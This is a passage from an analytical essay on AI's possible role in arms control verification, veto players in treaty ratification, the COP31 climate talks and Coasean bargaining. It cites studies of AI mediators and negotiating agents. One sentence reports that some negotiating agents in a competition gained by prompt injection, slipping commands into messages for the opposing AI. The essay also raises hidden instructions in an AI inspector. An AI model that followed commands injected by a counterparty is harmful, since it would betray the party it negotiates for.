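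The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials objected that the protocol would not catch cheats but would put military and commercial secrets at risk. In their view, it would fail both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory can quickly remove the evidence. Inspectors thorough enough to tell the difference could learn a drug company's trade secrets or the weak points in a country's defences against disease. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe (2023), describes the wider dilemma that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits.

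Secrecy was only one possible reason for the refusal. The Bush administration was suspicious of international treaties in general, and European governments were willing to accept the draft even though they also had large drug industries to protect. But the New York Times reported in September 2001 that American researchers had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat, and the government might have found this awkward to explain to inspectors.

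Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still discussing verification. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group made progress in August on a body to review new science, but remained divided over restrictions on exporting biological materials and technology. The group then had only five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, doubts whether this progress was enough to finish on time.

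### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The two countries now have no bilateral limits on strategic weapons and no inspections of them, though each can still watch the other's missile silos and bomber bases by satellite.

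*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding that the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. President Putin had already offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Washington declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In July, a Russian diplomat complained that the United States was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

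China has less reason than the United States or Russia to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while they each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A smaller arsenal may also be more vulnerable to a surprise attack, so China would risk more by revealing where its weapons are.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). President Trump said China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons in return for China halting its build-up, and called this "a hard thing" for him to do. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other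 two make deep cuts before it would negotiate. But the declaration gave no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said it would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Better monitoring would not have preserved New START's limits this year, because Washington turned down Putin's offer, hoping for a different agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it, and that they don't seem to be. Better monitoring might still make them more willing to negotiate, since a government has little reason to seek limits it cannot verify.

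### An inspector that keeps secrets

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI auditor that could check compliance without passing on the data it examines. Both parties would agree on its questions in advance. The auditor would examine all of one party's data, ask for anything that seemed missing, and tell both parties only its answers and whether it had been able to do its job properly. The data would then be deleted from its servers. More advanced versions might use robots to visit sites and interview staff.

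The INF sensor worked on this principle, but it could check only one simple fact. An AI auditor could assess matters that need judgement, such as whether a laboratory's equipment, purchases and records fit its claim to be making vaccines. The drug company would not have to show its methods to a rival's experts. The auditor could also keep its answer vague where that protected the inspected state. In the 1930s, for example, an auditor could have confirmed that Britain's stocks were below an agreed limit without revealing how far below.

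This could make agreements possible where none are now. If an AI inspector halved the useful information leaked from the military base in the earlier example, the inspected state could safely allow an 80% chance of detection. But AI could also make leaked information more valuable by combining details that look harmless separately. If AI raised the value of what leaked from the missile factory from 0.5 to 0.8 per point, the highest safe chance of detection would fall to 50% and the existing agreement would collapse.

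| Site and monitoring | Chance of detection needed | Highest safe chance of detection | Levels that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile factory, human inspectors | 60% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Military base, human inspectors | 60% | 40% | None |
| Military base, AI inspector that halves the leak | 60% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Missile factory, rival using AI to exploit the leak | 60% | 50% | None |

Both states would have to trust the inspector. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may suspect any third-party monitor of favouring its rival or of being open to the rival's spies, as happened in Iraq. An AI inspector would arouse the same suspicions. Engineers from both sides could take a simple sensor apart, but would find it much harder to rule out a hidden instruction in a large AI model. They would also have to check that the approved software was actually running and that the inspected state was not feeding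 it false data. Superhuman AI might help design a system that both sides could check, but each would want to check it with its own AI.

Forethought says the most useful versions may need to be very reliable, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits. False alarms would be a particular danger in arms control. Coe and Vaynman note that the more often monitoring wrongly reports a violation, the harder it is to sustain a deal, because a state that keeps its promises may be punished anyway.

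AI could also make some inspectors unnecessary by finding weapons in satellite images. Coe and Vaynman think that better sensing technology has already helped states reach more agreements. But a system that could find every mobile missile to verify a treaty could also help a state attack them. Fearon shows that a large advantage from striking first shrinks the range of peaceful settlements that both sides would keep.

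Even a perfect inspector could not make a state respond to cheating. Two nuclear rivals have more reason to respond than the members of Barrett's climate treaty, because a state that rearms protects itself, while the climate treaty's members would hurt themselves by punishing a cheat. But governments may still hesitate. NIPP (2026), from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

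An inspector that both sides had accepted in advance would have made it harder for Russia to deny the charge, and might have persuaded American allies sooner. Such an inspector would make less difference under the Biological Weapons Convention, where complaints go to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and the United States can each veto action there, even if an inspector has proved that they cheated.

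## Veto players and supermajority ratification

Permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions. Under less well-known rules, 34 US senators can block a treaty, and almost any government can block a decision at the UN climate talks by objecting. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis worked out when people with such powers can agree, and his model helps show what an adviser could do for them.

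### When the players can agree

In a simple model, climate policies are points on a line, with stricter ones further to the right. Two parties must both consent to any change. One party's ideal policy is at 2 and the other's is at 6, and each prefers policies closer to its ideal.

If the status quo is 0, the first party, whose ideal policy is 2, prefers anything between 0 and 4. The second party, whose ideal policy is 6, prefers anything between 0 and 12. The winset is the set of policies both parties prefer to the status quo, which here is everything between 0 and 4. If the status quo is 4, the first party wants to loosen it and the second wants to tighten it, so no change can pass. No change can pass from any other status quo between 2 and 6, inclusive, either.

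| Status quo | Party at 2 prefers | Party at 6 prefers | Can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 11 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | Nothing |
| 8 | −4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |

With the status quo at 0, a good adviser could be very useful. The parties may not know each other's limits, and an AI that worked them out could show that a policy just short of 4 would pass, even though everyone was arguing about a policy at 1. With the status quo at 4, no other policy would pass, so even a perfect adviser could not find one.

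The adviser could still try to change what the parties want. Suppose it convinces the first party that warming will do more harm than the party thought, and the party's favourite policy moves from 2 to 3. The party still finds the status quo too strict, so nothing passes. If its favourite moves to 5, both parties will accept anything between 4 and 6. New evidence can therefore shift a party's views a long way without changing policy, and then a little more can end the deadlock.

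Adding veto players doesn't always make change harder, because the distance between them matters more than their number. A third party at 4 would not change any row of the table, since a party between the other two accepts anything they both accept. But a third party at 0.5 would cut the first winset from 0–4 to 0–1.

### The 67th senator

A supermajority rule gives a veto to a group rather than a particular person. If all 100 US senators vote on a treaty and we rank them from most to least supportive, approval depends on the 67th senator under the two-thirds rule, rather than the 51st as it would under simple majority rule. An adviser who softens the most hostile senators' opposition won't get the treaty approved unless the 67th senator also supports it.

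The supermajority rule is not much of a barrier when hardly anyone expects to lose from a treaty. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. The nuclear test ban faced much more difficulty, and the Senate was only one of the obstacles.

Diplomats negotiated the nuclear test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. In August 1996 India blocked the text, objecting that the nuclear powers would not commit to disarming by a fixed date. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, where it passed in September by 158 votes to 3. But India still had a second veto, because the treaty takes effect only once 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and India is one of them. Britain, China and Russia had wanted such a rule so that no country with nuclear potential could stay outside the treaty while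 they gave up testing.

President Clinton signed the treaty that month and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and climate change. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, Democrats threatened in September 1999 to hold up the Senate's other business. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, surprised them by offering a vote within days. They accepted, although the terms allowed only 18 hours of debate and one amendment from each party's leaders. The Senate had spent 23 days on committee hearings and nine on floor debate for the INF Treaty.

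On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, with one voting "present". That was 19 short of the 67 it needed. It would have failed under simple majority rule too, so the two-thirds requirement was not the only reason for its defeat.

The rules for delaying the vote were even stricter. Sixty-two senators said they would rather postpone it, but changing the timetable needed the consent of all 100, and a few conservatives refused. Democrats then tried a manoeuvre that required only a majority. Lott did not endorse it, which made the vote a test of party loyalty, and the Democrats lost 55–45.

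### Would better analysis have saved the test ban?

The treaty had expert backing, including endorsements from 32 Nobel laureates in physics and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Kimball (2009), in *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, cites the Republican senator Jon Kyl's claim that 34 senators had agreed by 14 September to vote no. The hearings did not begin until 5 October, when even the best testimony would have come too late.

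Some senators might have listened earlier. Richard Lugar, an influential Republican on foreign policy who voted no, said that many of his colleagues knew little about the treaty. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories also gave undecided senators a reason to hesitate. They testified that the US plan to maintain its warheads through experiments and other research, without test explosions, was "uncharted waters". They supported the treaty only if the government fully funded this plan and adopted six safeguards, including a right to withdraw if a vital weapon became unreliable.

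The White House would also have benefited from better political advice. Kimball describes Democrats who pressed for Senate action, apparently unaware that opponents had been quietly collecting votes. An AI that counted votes accurately would have told them to refuse Lott's offer. Refusing could have spared the treaty a humiliating defeat, though it would still have been 19 votes short of ratification.

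The years since then are a better test of what evidence can do. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that the country could keep its warheads reliable without test explosions if it paid for the work. In 2006 the weapons laboratories found that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 85 years, about twice the earlier official estimate. By 2009 about 280 of the 321 planned monitoring stations were in place, more than double the number in 1999. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, said his fellow Republicans might have been right to vote no in 1999 but would be right to vote yes now.

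President Obama had promised that year to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Senate never voted on the test ban again. A nuclear treaty could still win a two-thirds majority. Senators approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after Obama had promised more money for the weapons laboratories. His administration evidently did not expect 67 votes for the test ban.

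This is discouraging for anyone who expects better evidence to overcome a veto, because scientists had directly addressed the two main technical objections. But without a second vote, we can't tell how many senators had changed their minds because of the evidence. Kimball ran the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, and opponents did not agree that scientists had met their objections.

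One of those objections was that the treaty bans any nuclear explosion without defining the term. The United States takes the ban to cover even the smallest nuclear yield, and opponents suspected that Russia did not. Seismic monitoring cannot resolve a disagreement over a definition, and the smallest explosions are very hard to detect. Opponents also argued that the United States had let its weapons factories decay, which made it risky to give up testing. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, particularly disliked the idea of a permanent ban.

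An AI could probably estimate an old warhead's reliability more precisely, and might draft a definition that both countries could accept. A senator would still have to decide how much risk to take in return for stopping other countries' tests. Some opponents had partisan concerns. Senator Bob Smith argued against postponing the 1999 vote because a delay would let the White House claim victory, an objection that better technical information could not resolve.

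Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. No one in its lower house voted against the withdrawal. When Kimball wrote, 150 countries had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not. The total has since risen to 178, not counting Russia, but nine of the 44 are still missing because Indonesia has ratified and Russia has withdrawn. Of the other eight, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

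Because of the 44-country rule, 29 further ratifications have therefore done almost nothing to bring the treaty into force. But the veto-holders have not blocked the treaty's monitoring network, which already operates and detected North Korea's tests. On-site inspections, which would help most with small explosions, cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

### The collapse in Antalya

Governments never agreed on a voting rule for the UN climate talks, so they adopt decisions by consensus, which means that nobody formally objects. A determined chair can sometimes declare a decision adopted despite one or two objectors, but can't easily ignore a large bloc. Just before the latest summit, Sarfraz (2026) complained in *How consensus became a veto on climate action* that a handful of governments can block a decision after countries have negotiated for years.

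That summit, COP31, took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed a main political text called the Antalya Pact. Das (2026) reports in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and aimed to raise electricity's share of energy use to 35% by 2035. It also called for carbon capture on a huge scale but did not explicitly mention the need to move away from fossil fuels. The talks ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting the pact.

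Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. Its later review, *Media reaction* (2026), counts at least 32 countries against the text, most of them EU members. By Carbon Brief's account, they found the text too weak. Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026), a blog that campaigns for voting reform, reports that the Marshall Islands said it would not compromise its future to benefit fossil fuel interests.

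Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries, blames the EU for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on climate finance, which they cared about more. Their account of the private meetings comes from unnamed sources.

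The two readings largely agree about who objected at the end but disagree about who should have given way. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) adds that the African Group thought rich countries should take the blame for the pact's weakness, but did not want to kill it. The draft no longer included an earlier proposal for at least $120 billion a year to help poor countries adapt to climate change.

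The dispute over fossil fuels closely resembles the third row of the table. At the 2023 summit in Dubai, governments had agreed to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, so that was the status quo. The EU and its allies wanted to build on it. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, as saying that Saudi Arabia's response was "these words must be out". Almost any change would have made one side feel worse off. The presidency tried to satisfy both by referring to the whole Dubai agreement without naming fossil fuels. Oil producers could accept that, but the EU saw it as a retreat.

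Vetoes also serve countries that want stronger measures. Small islands have little money or military power, but at a consensus meeting they can at least refuse to endorse a text they consider dangerous. *Le Monde* argued that disagreement at Antalya was better than a compromise that moved backwards (editorial carried in dpa-AFX's *Pressestimme/'Le Monde'* (2026)).

The veto did less damage than the headlines suggested. Reuters' *Countries react as COP31 climate talks collapse* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general expressing deep disappointment, but Carbon Brief points out that governments adopted many other, often limited, decisions. Around 80 countries also signed up separately to the electricity target.

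AI could have helped with the chaotic negotiations. Chatterjee and Kung say several groups of developing countries waited days for a new draft without being consulted. AI assistants could have consulted every delegation at once and tested thousands of wordings against their objections. But the COP Observatory says everyone entered the final session knowing the pact would fail. By then the delegates understood each other's positions well enough. An AI might still have found a trade between fossil fuel wording and climate finance, since different groups cared most about each.

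### What the statistics can tell us

In *Vetoing Co-operation* (2007), Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse found that countries with more veto players were less likely to form trade agreements in the second half of the twentieth century. Madden (2014) similarly found in *Green Means Stop* that rich democracies adopted fewer climate measures where more players could block them.

These results support the theory, but they only roughly indicate what would happen if a country removed a veto. Countries with many veto players, such as the United States, differ from others in many ways that also affect climate policy. Counting measures gives a weak subsidy much the same weight as a strong carbon price. The number of players is also an imperfect measure of the obstacle, since in the earlier example a player at 4 changes nothing, while a player at 0.5 blocks nearly everything.

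Counting failed votes understates the effect of a veto, because governments seldom submit a treaty they expect to be rejected. The US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty once, in 1999, and expected opposition has probably kept it from another vote since. Vetoes also deter people from making proposals at all, which is the hardest effect to measure and may be the largest.

None of these studies examined superhuman advisers. Countries with many veto players may do less partly because negotiators fail to find deals that every veto player would accept. AI could then narrow the gap with other countries, but not if no such deals exist. Counting vetoes and laws can't distinguish between these explanations.

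### Going round a veto

American presidents often avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires by making an executive agreement, which also binds the country internationally. Some of these agreements rest on the president's own powers and others on a law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. President Trump withdrew in November 2020, President Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026.

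Senate approval did not stop presidents from withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Still, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) compared American treaties with executive agreements and found that the treaties tended to last longer. Senate approval may not be the cause, because presidents may choose the treaty route for commitments that already have broad support.

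Good drafting can make up for some of this fragility. A country can join the Paris Agreement in 30 days, but no country could give notice to withdraw during the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, yet the country was outside the agreement for less than four months. AI advisers could look for more provisions like this one. The delay worked partly by luck, however, because Trump lost the 2020 election. The second withdrawal took only a year.

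Majority voting would remove the veto at the climate talks, but the countries that would lose their veto can use it to block the change. Panama demanded in Antalya that countries be able to decide by simple majority when consensus fails, and *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that independent experts want new voting rules. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed a voting rule years ago, but governments set the proposal aside again on the summit's first day, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026).

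A majority vote might not have produced the result Panama wanted. Nearly 200 governments take part in the talks, and if most of those that did not object had voted for the pact, it would have passed easily despite the objections of Panama and the Marshall Islands. A presidency that needed only a majority could have ignored Saudi Arabia and written a stronger draft, but it isn't clear that a majority wanted one. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the EU claimed that 130 countries backed its demand on fossil fuels, but more than 100 developing countries did not support it.

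Outvoted countries may also refuse to comply. The General Assembly voted to adopt a test ban treaty in 1996 but could not make India sign it. If a majority at the climate talks adopted a plan to phase out oil, Saudi Arabia would keep producing it. Voting is more useful for decisions the majority can carry out on its own, such as how to spend money its members have already paid into a fund.

Willing countries can also act without those that block agreement. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, Saudi Arabia and Russia would not accept a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm. Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a separate summit on the subject, and Brazil planned to continue work on the roadmap outside the formal talks, as WRI reports. Such a group can act faster and set more ambitious goals, because even its least willing member is much more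 willing than the countries left out. But it binds only countries that mostly wanted to act already, and the others can free ride on their emissions cuts.

Supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines negotiated it outside the Conference on Disarmament. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, as fear of Russia grew, five members that border it decided to leave. A coalition without the most dangerous states can hold together for years and then lose the members that feel most threatened by them.

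### What vetoes protect

Vetoes can stop bad decisions as well as good ones. Suppose a reform would make 51 voters better off by 1 unit each and the other 49 worse off by 5 units each. It would pass by majority vote, although it would leave the country 194 units worse off. A two-thirds rule would block it, but would also block a reform that made 60 voters better off by 5 units each and 40 worse off by 1 unit each, for a net gain of 260 units.

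Vetoes also make it harder to repeal a good measure quickly. Australia's Senate rejected the repeal of the carbon charge in March 2014, and the charge survived until newly elected senators took their seats in July. Russia's parliament put up no such resistance in 2023. Whether a government wants more vetoes should depend partly on whether it has already adopted the measures it cares about.

Superhuman advice would weaken one argument for vetoes. If legislators could trust an AI to find the flaws in a plan, they would have less need for a second chamber to catch mistakes, and they could study a treaty properly in days instead of months. The Senate could have used that help in 1999, when its debate was hasty despite its strict rules. But a correct forecast would not protect the 49 voters in the first reform. They would learn from it exactly what they were about to lose, and would want their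 veto even more.

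## Side payments and package deals designed by AI

If a measure's total gains exceed its total losses, the winners can compensate the losers for accepting it. A two-thirds rule would normally block a reform that gives 60 voters 5 units each and leaves the other 40 voters 1 unit worse off each. But if each winner gave up 1.33 units, each loser would receive 2 and end up 1 unit ahead, and all 100 could vote yes.

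The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960. Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 of damage to a neighbour and a filter costs 60. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it 80 to fit one. The air ends up clean either way, and the law decides only who pays. Coase knew that real bargains are rarely so easy, because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. These transaction costs become prohibitive when the smoke drifts over a million homes.

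### An agent for everyone

AI could make such bargains much easier to strike. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents in moments. A diesel truck's agent could pay a "clean air fee" to the families on a street, or choose another route if the fee was too high. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition and set a price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, hopes that such agents will eventually help fund national public goods and perhaps settle disputes between states.

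When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, the last owner to agree can hold out for most of the profit. Krier suggests that the owners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately tells the software the least they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier thinks an owner who exaggerates only risks losing the deal. He would also charge a fee to people who persistently name absurd prices, and make any coalition that blocks a project compensate those the veto harms.

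The club is easier to exploit than Krier suggests. If nine owners would accept €40,000 and the tenth wants €60,000, the common price must be €60,000 to satisfy everyone. The tenth owner can raise it to €80,000 by claiming to need that much, and the deal will still go through if the developer can afford €800,000 for all ten. Krier's fees would discourage this, but somebody needs the authority to impose them, and Saudi Arabia is very unlikely to agree to pay for using its veto at the climate talks.

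Krier acknowledges that bargaining has to start from an agreed set of rights, and that choosing them is a political decision. In climate policy, countries are mostly free to produce oil, so those that want it left in the ground would have to pay, and each would prefer that the others did. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park untouched if the rest of the world contributed $3.6 billion. Ecuador had received only about $13 million by 2013, when it gave up and approved drilling. AI agents could have contacted every possible donor, but an agent that served its donor faithfully might well have advised letting others pay.

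### Why secrets block good deals

Private information can prevent a deal even when bargaining takes no time or money. Suppose a government wants to pay a company to close a coal plant. The cost to the company and the value to the government could each be anything from zero to €100 million, with every amount equally likely. Each side knows only its own figure. Whenever the value is higher than the cost, some price would leave both better off.

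*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can secure all these deals if both sides are free to refuse and no outsider subsidises them. In this example, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least €25 million.

One procedure that performs this well is simple. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the government's is higher, they agree on the midpoint. A company whose true cost is €40 million does best to ask for €51.7 million, while a government whose true value is €60 million does best to offer €48.3 million. The offer is below the asking price, so they miss a deal worth €20 million, although neither has made a mistake. By asking for slightly more than its true cost, the company loses only deals that would have earned it almost nothing and gets a better price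 in the rest.

A deal would be worthwhile in half of all cases, but the two sides reach one in only 28% of all cases. The deals they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still get about 84% of the possible gain. Perfectly rational AI agents could not do better, because the limit comes from the incentive to exaggerate. Forethought concedes that parties would sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral AI mediator.

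Missing these deals makes inaction more likely. McKelvey and Page (2000) found in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that, under similar assumptions, even the most efficient bargaining procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are.

AI could still help a great deal by reducing the uncertainty. If it showed that the cost was between €30 million and €50 million and the value between €50 million and €90 million, a price of €50 million would suit both sides wherever the true figures fell. Even if the cost and the value could each be anywhere from €40 million to €60 million, the two sides would miss only deals worth less than €5 million. The theorem is therefore a much smaller obstacle to measures whose benefits to the payer clearly exceed their costs.

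The company could also let an AI auditor read its accounts and report only what closure would cost. A company with low costs would want to refuse, but refusing would look suspicious if the audit was cheap and secure. Companies with the highest costs would gladly agree to the audit, so the government would infer that those that refused had lower costs. This works for facts recorded in documents, but less well for a minister's private view of how badly the government needs a deal.

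An outside subsidy could remove the limit too. In the example, it would have to average at least €16.7 million per negotiation, as much as the average gain from bargaining. The two sides would keep the money, but somebody would have to raise it. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found efficient procedures that need no subsidy but leave some participants expecting to lose. A legislature can impose such a procedure on its citizens, but a sovereign state can refuse to take part.

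Competition can also help, since research cited in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. An AI could look for additional sellers, but if only one country holds a veto, it has no competitors.

### Compensation that may never arrive

Losers also have to believe that they will receive the money. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why societies don't bargain their way to good policies. He argued that courts can enforce business contracts, but nobody can force those who hold political power to keep their promises. For example, a ruler who gave up power in return for a pension would have no way to make the new government pay it.

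Suppose a coal region has enough votes in parliament to block the closure of a plant, which would cost the region €100 million. The government offers €10 million a year for 12 years. Once the plant has closed, the region has little to bargain with. If the first payment is certain but each later year brings a 10% chance that the government cancels all remaining payments, the offer is worth about €72 million on average, so the region should refuse it. Paying €14 million a year would just make up for the risk, but would also give later governments more reason to cancel. An AI that correctly estimated the risk could make the region less willing to sign.

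Krier concedes that a government can always break its promises, but argues that AI agents would create a public record of what everyone was owed, which would make doing so politically costly, and that automated audits would restrain officials. These measures should help against hidden corruption, but governments can also withdraw payments openly, as Canada's did when it ended its consumer carbon charge along with the rebates.

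Some agreements depend less on trust. The government could pay the region on the day the plant was demolished, or sign a contract with the owner that the country's courts would enforce. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, reports that players achieved better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them meant redistributing political power. AI could help find such arrangements within a country, but rival states have no shared court that could enforce a contract between them.

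### Threats and refusals

Paying people to stop doing harm can encourage them to do more of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical plants could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian plants generated far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. A state could similarly announce a coal plant or a missile programme in order to be paid for cancelling it. An AI might expose the bluff by working out whether the project made sense without the payment, but the state could use its own AI to make the plan look more convincing.

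Some people refuse money on principle. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the proposal included compensation. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found that Israelis and Palestinians who regarded a disputed issue as sacred became angrier when a proposed peace deal also offered them money. They were less hostile when the other side gave up something that it held sacred. In such cases, an AI adviser might recommend a symbolic concession instead of a larger payment.

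Krier acknowledges that his system cannot "price the non-negotiable". He says nobody can usefully bargain with a terrorist who intends to release a pathogen, so the state has to prevent the attack.

### AI as mediator and negotiator

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is about finding words that people can agree on. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported tests of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a contentious British political question, the AI drafted a group statement, and the AI revised it after the participants criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

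This is a real achievement, but the participants did not have to give anything up to endorse a statement. A farmer and an environmentalist may both support a sentence about treating rural areas fairly and still disagree about who should pay a fuel tax.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 participants each played an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal, but got no bonus if either side walked away. AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators, and the sellers' messages became less negative afterwards.

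Even so, 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The mediators could see what each side said it wanted most, so hidden priorities can't fully explain the failures. The human mediators were untrained, and a professional or a more capable AI might have done better.

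AI agents reach agreement far more often when they negotiate with each other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The agents made a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain before counting the cost of delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and this delay used up 21–34% of the possible gain. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the most capable models never did.

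Only the buyer had private information in these negotiations, so they don't test the harder case in which both sides do. The agents also had no voters to answer to. The split of the gain depended mainly on how patient each agent had been told to be. Governments could therefore benefit from telling their agents to hold out, but if they all did so, talks might drag on.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found a similar tension in a competition where 253 entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached more deals, but dominant agents got more from the deals they made. Some agents benefited from prompt injection, which means slipping commands into a message for the other side's AI to follow. A foreign ministry would need very good protection against this before it let an AI negotiate a treaty.

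Package deals become harder to find as more parties join. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent one good and made it want another. Two agents could easily swap, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. Once the researchers introduced money and an exchange, every trade succeeded. Governments usually have to barter, however, because a vote on fossil fuels or a share of a vaccine has no market price. Better models could probably manage larger groups without money.

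In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but to create new problems such as congestion. An AI that can produce a thousand proposals overnight could overwhelm a small country's delegation unless that country had a capable AI of its own.

### Paying for votes and power stations

Governments sometimes make successful side payments without AI. To win Senate approval for New START in 2010, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the country's nuclear weapons complex, including $4.1 billion that he added in November, in the final weeks of bargaining. The leading Republican negotiator, Jon Kyl, still voted no, but 13 Republicans voted yes, including both senators from Tennessee, where the government planned to build a new uranium plant.

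The senators could not take back their approval, but the payment that helped win their votes could still be cut. Congress gave the weapons programme less than Obama requested for 2012, and in February that year his administration postponed a planned plutonium laboratory in New Mexico for at least five years. Acemoglu's commitment problem applied here, but it did not prevent the deal, perhaps because the senators expected to have other chances to fight for the money. An AI might have told Obama sooner which senators the money could win over, but it could not have guaranteed the budgets of later years.

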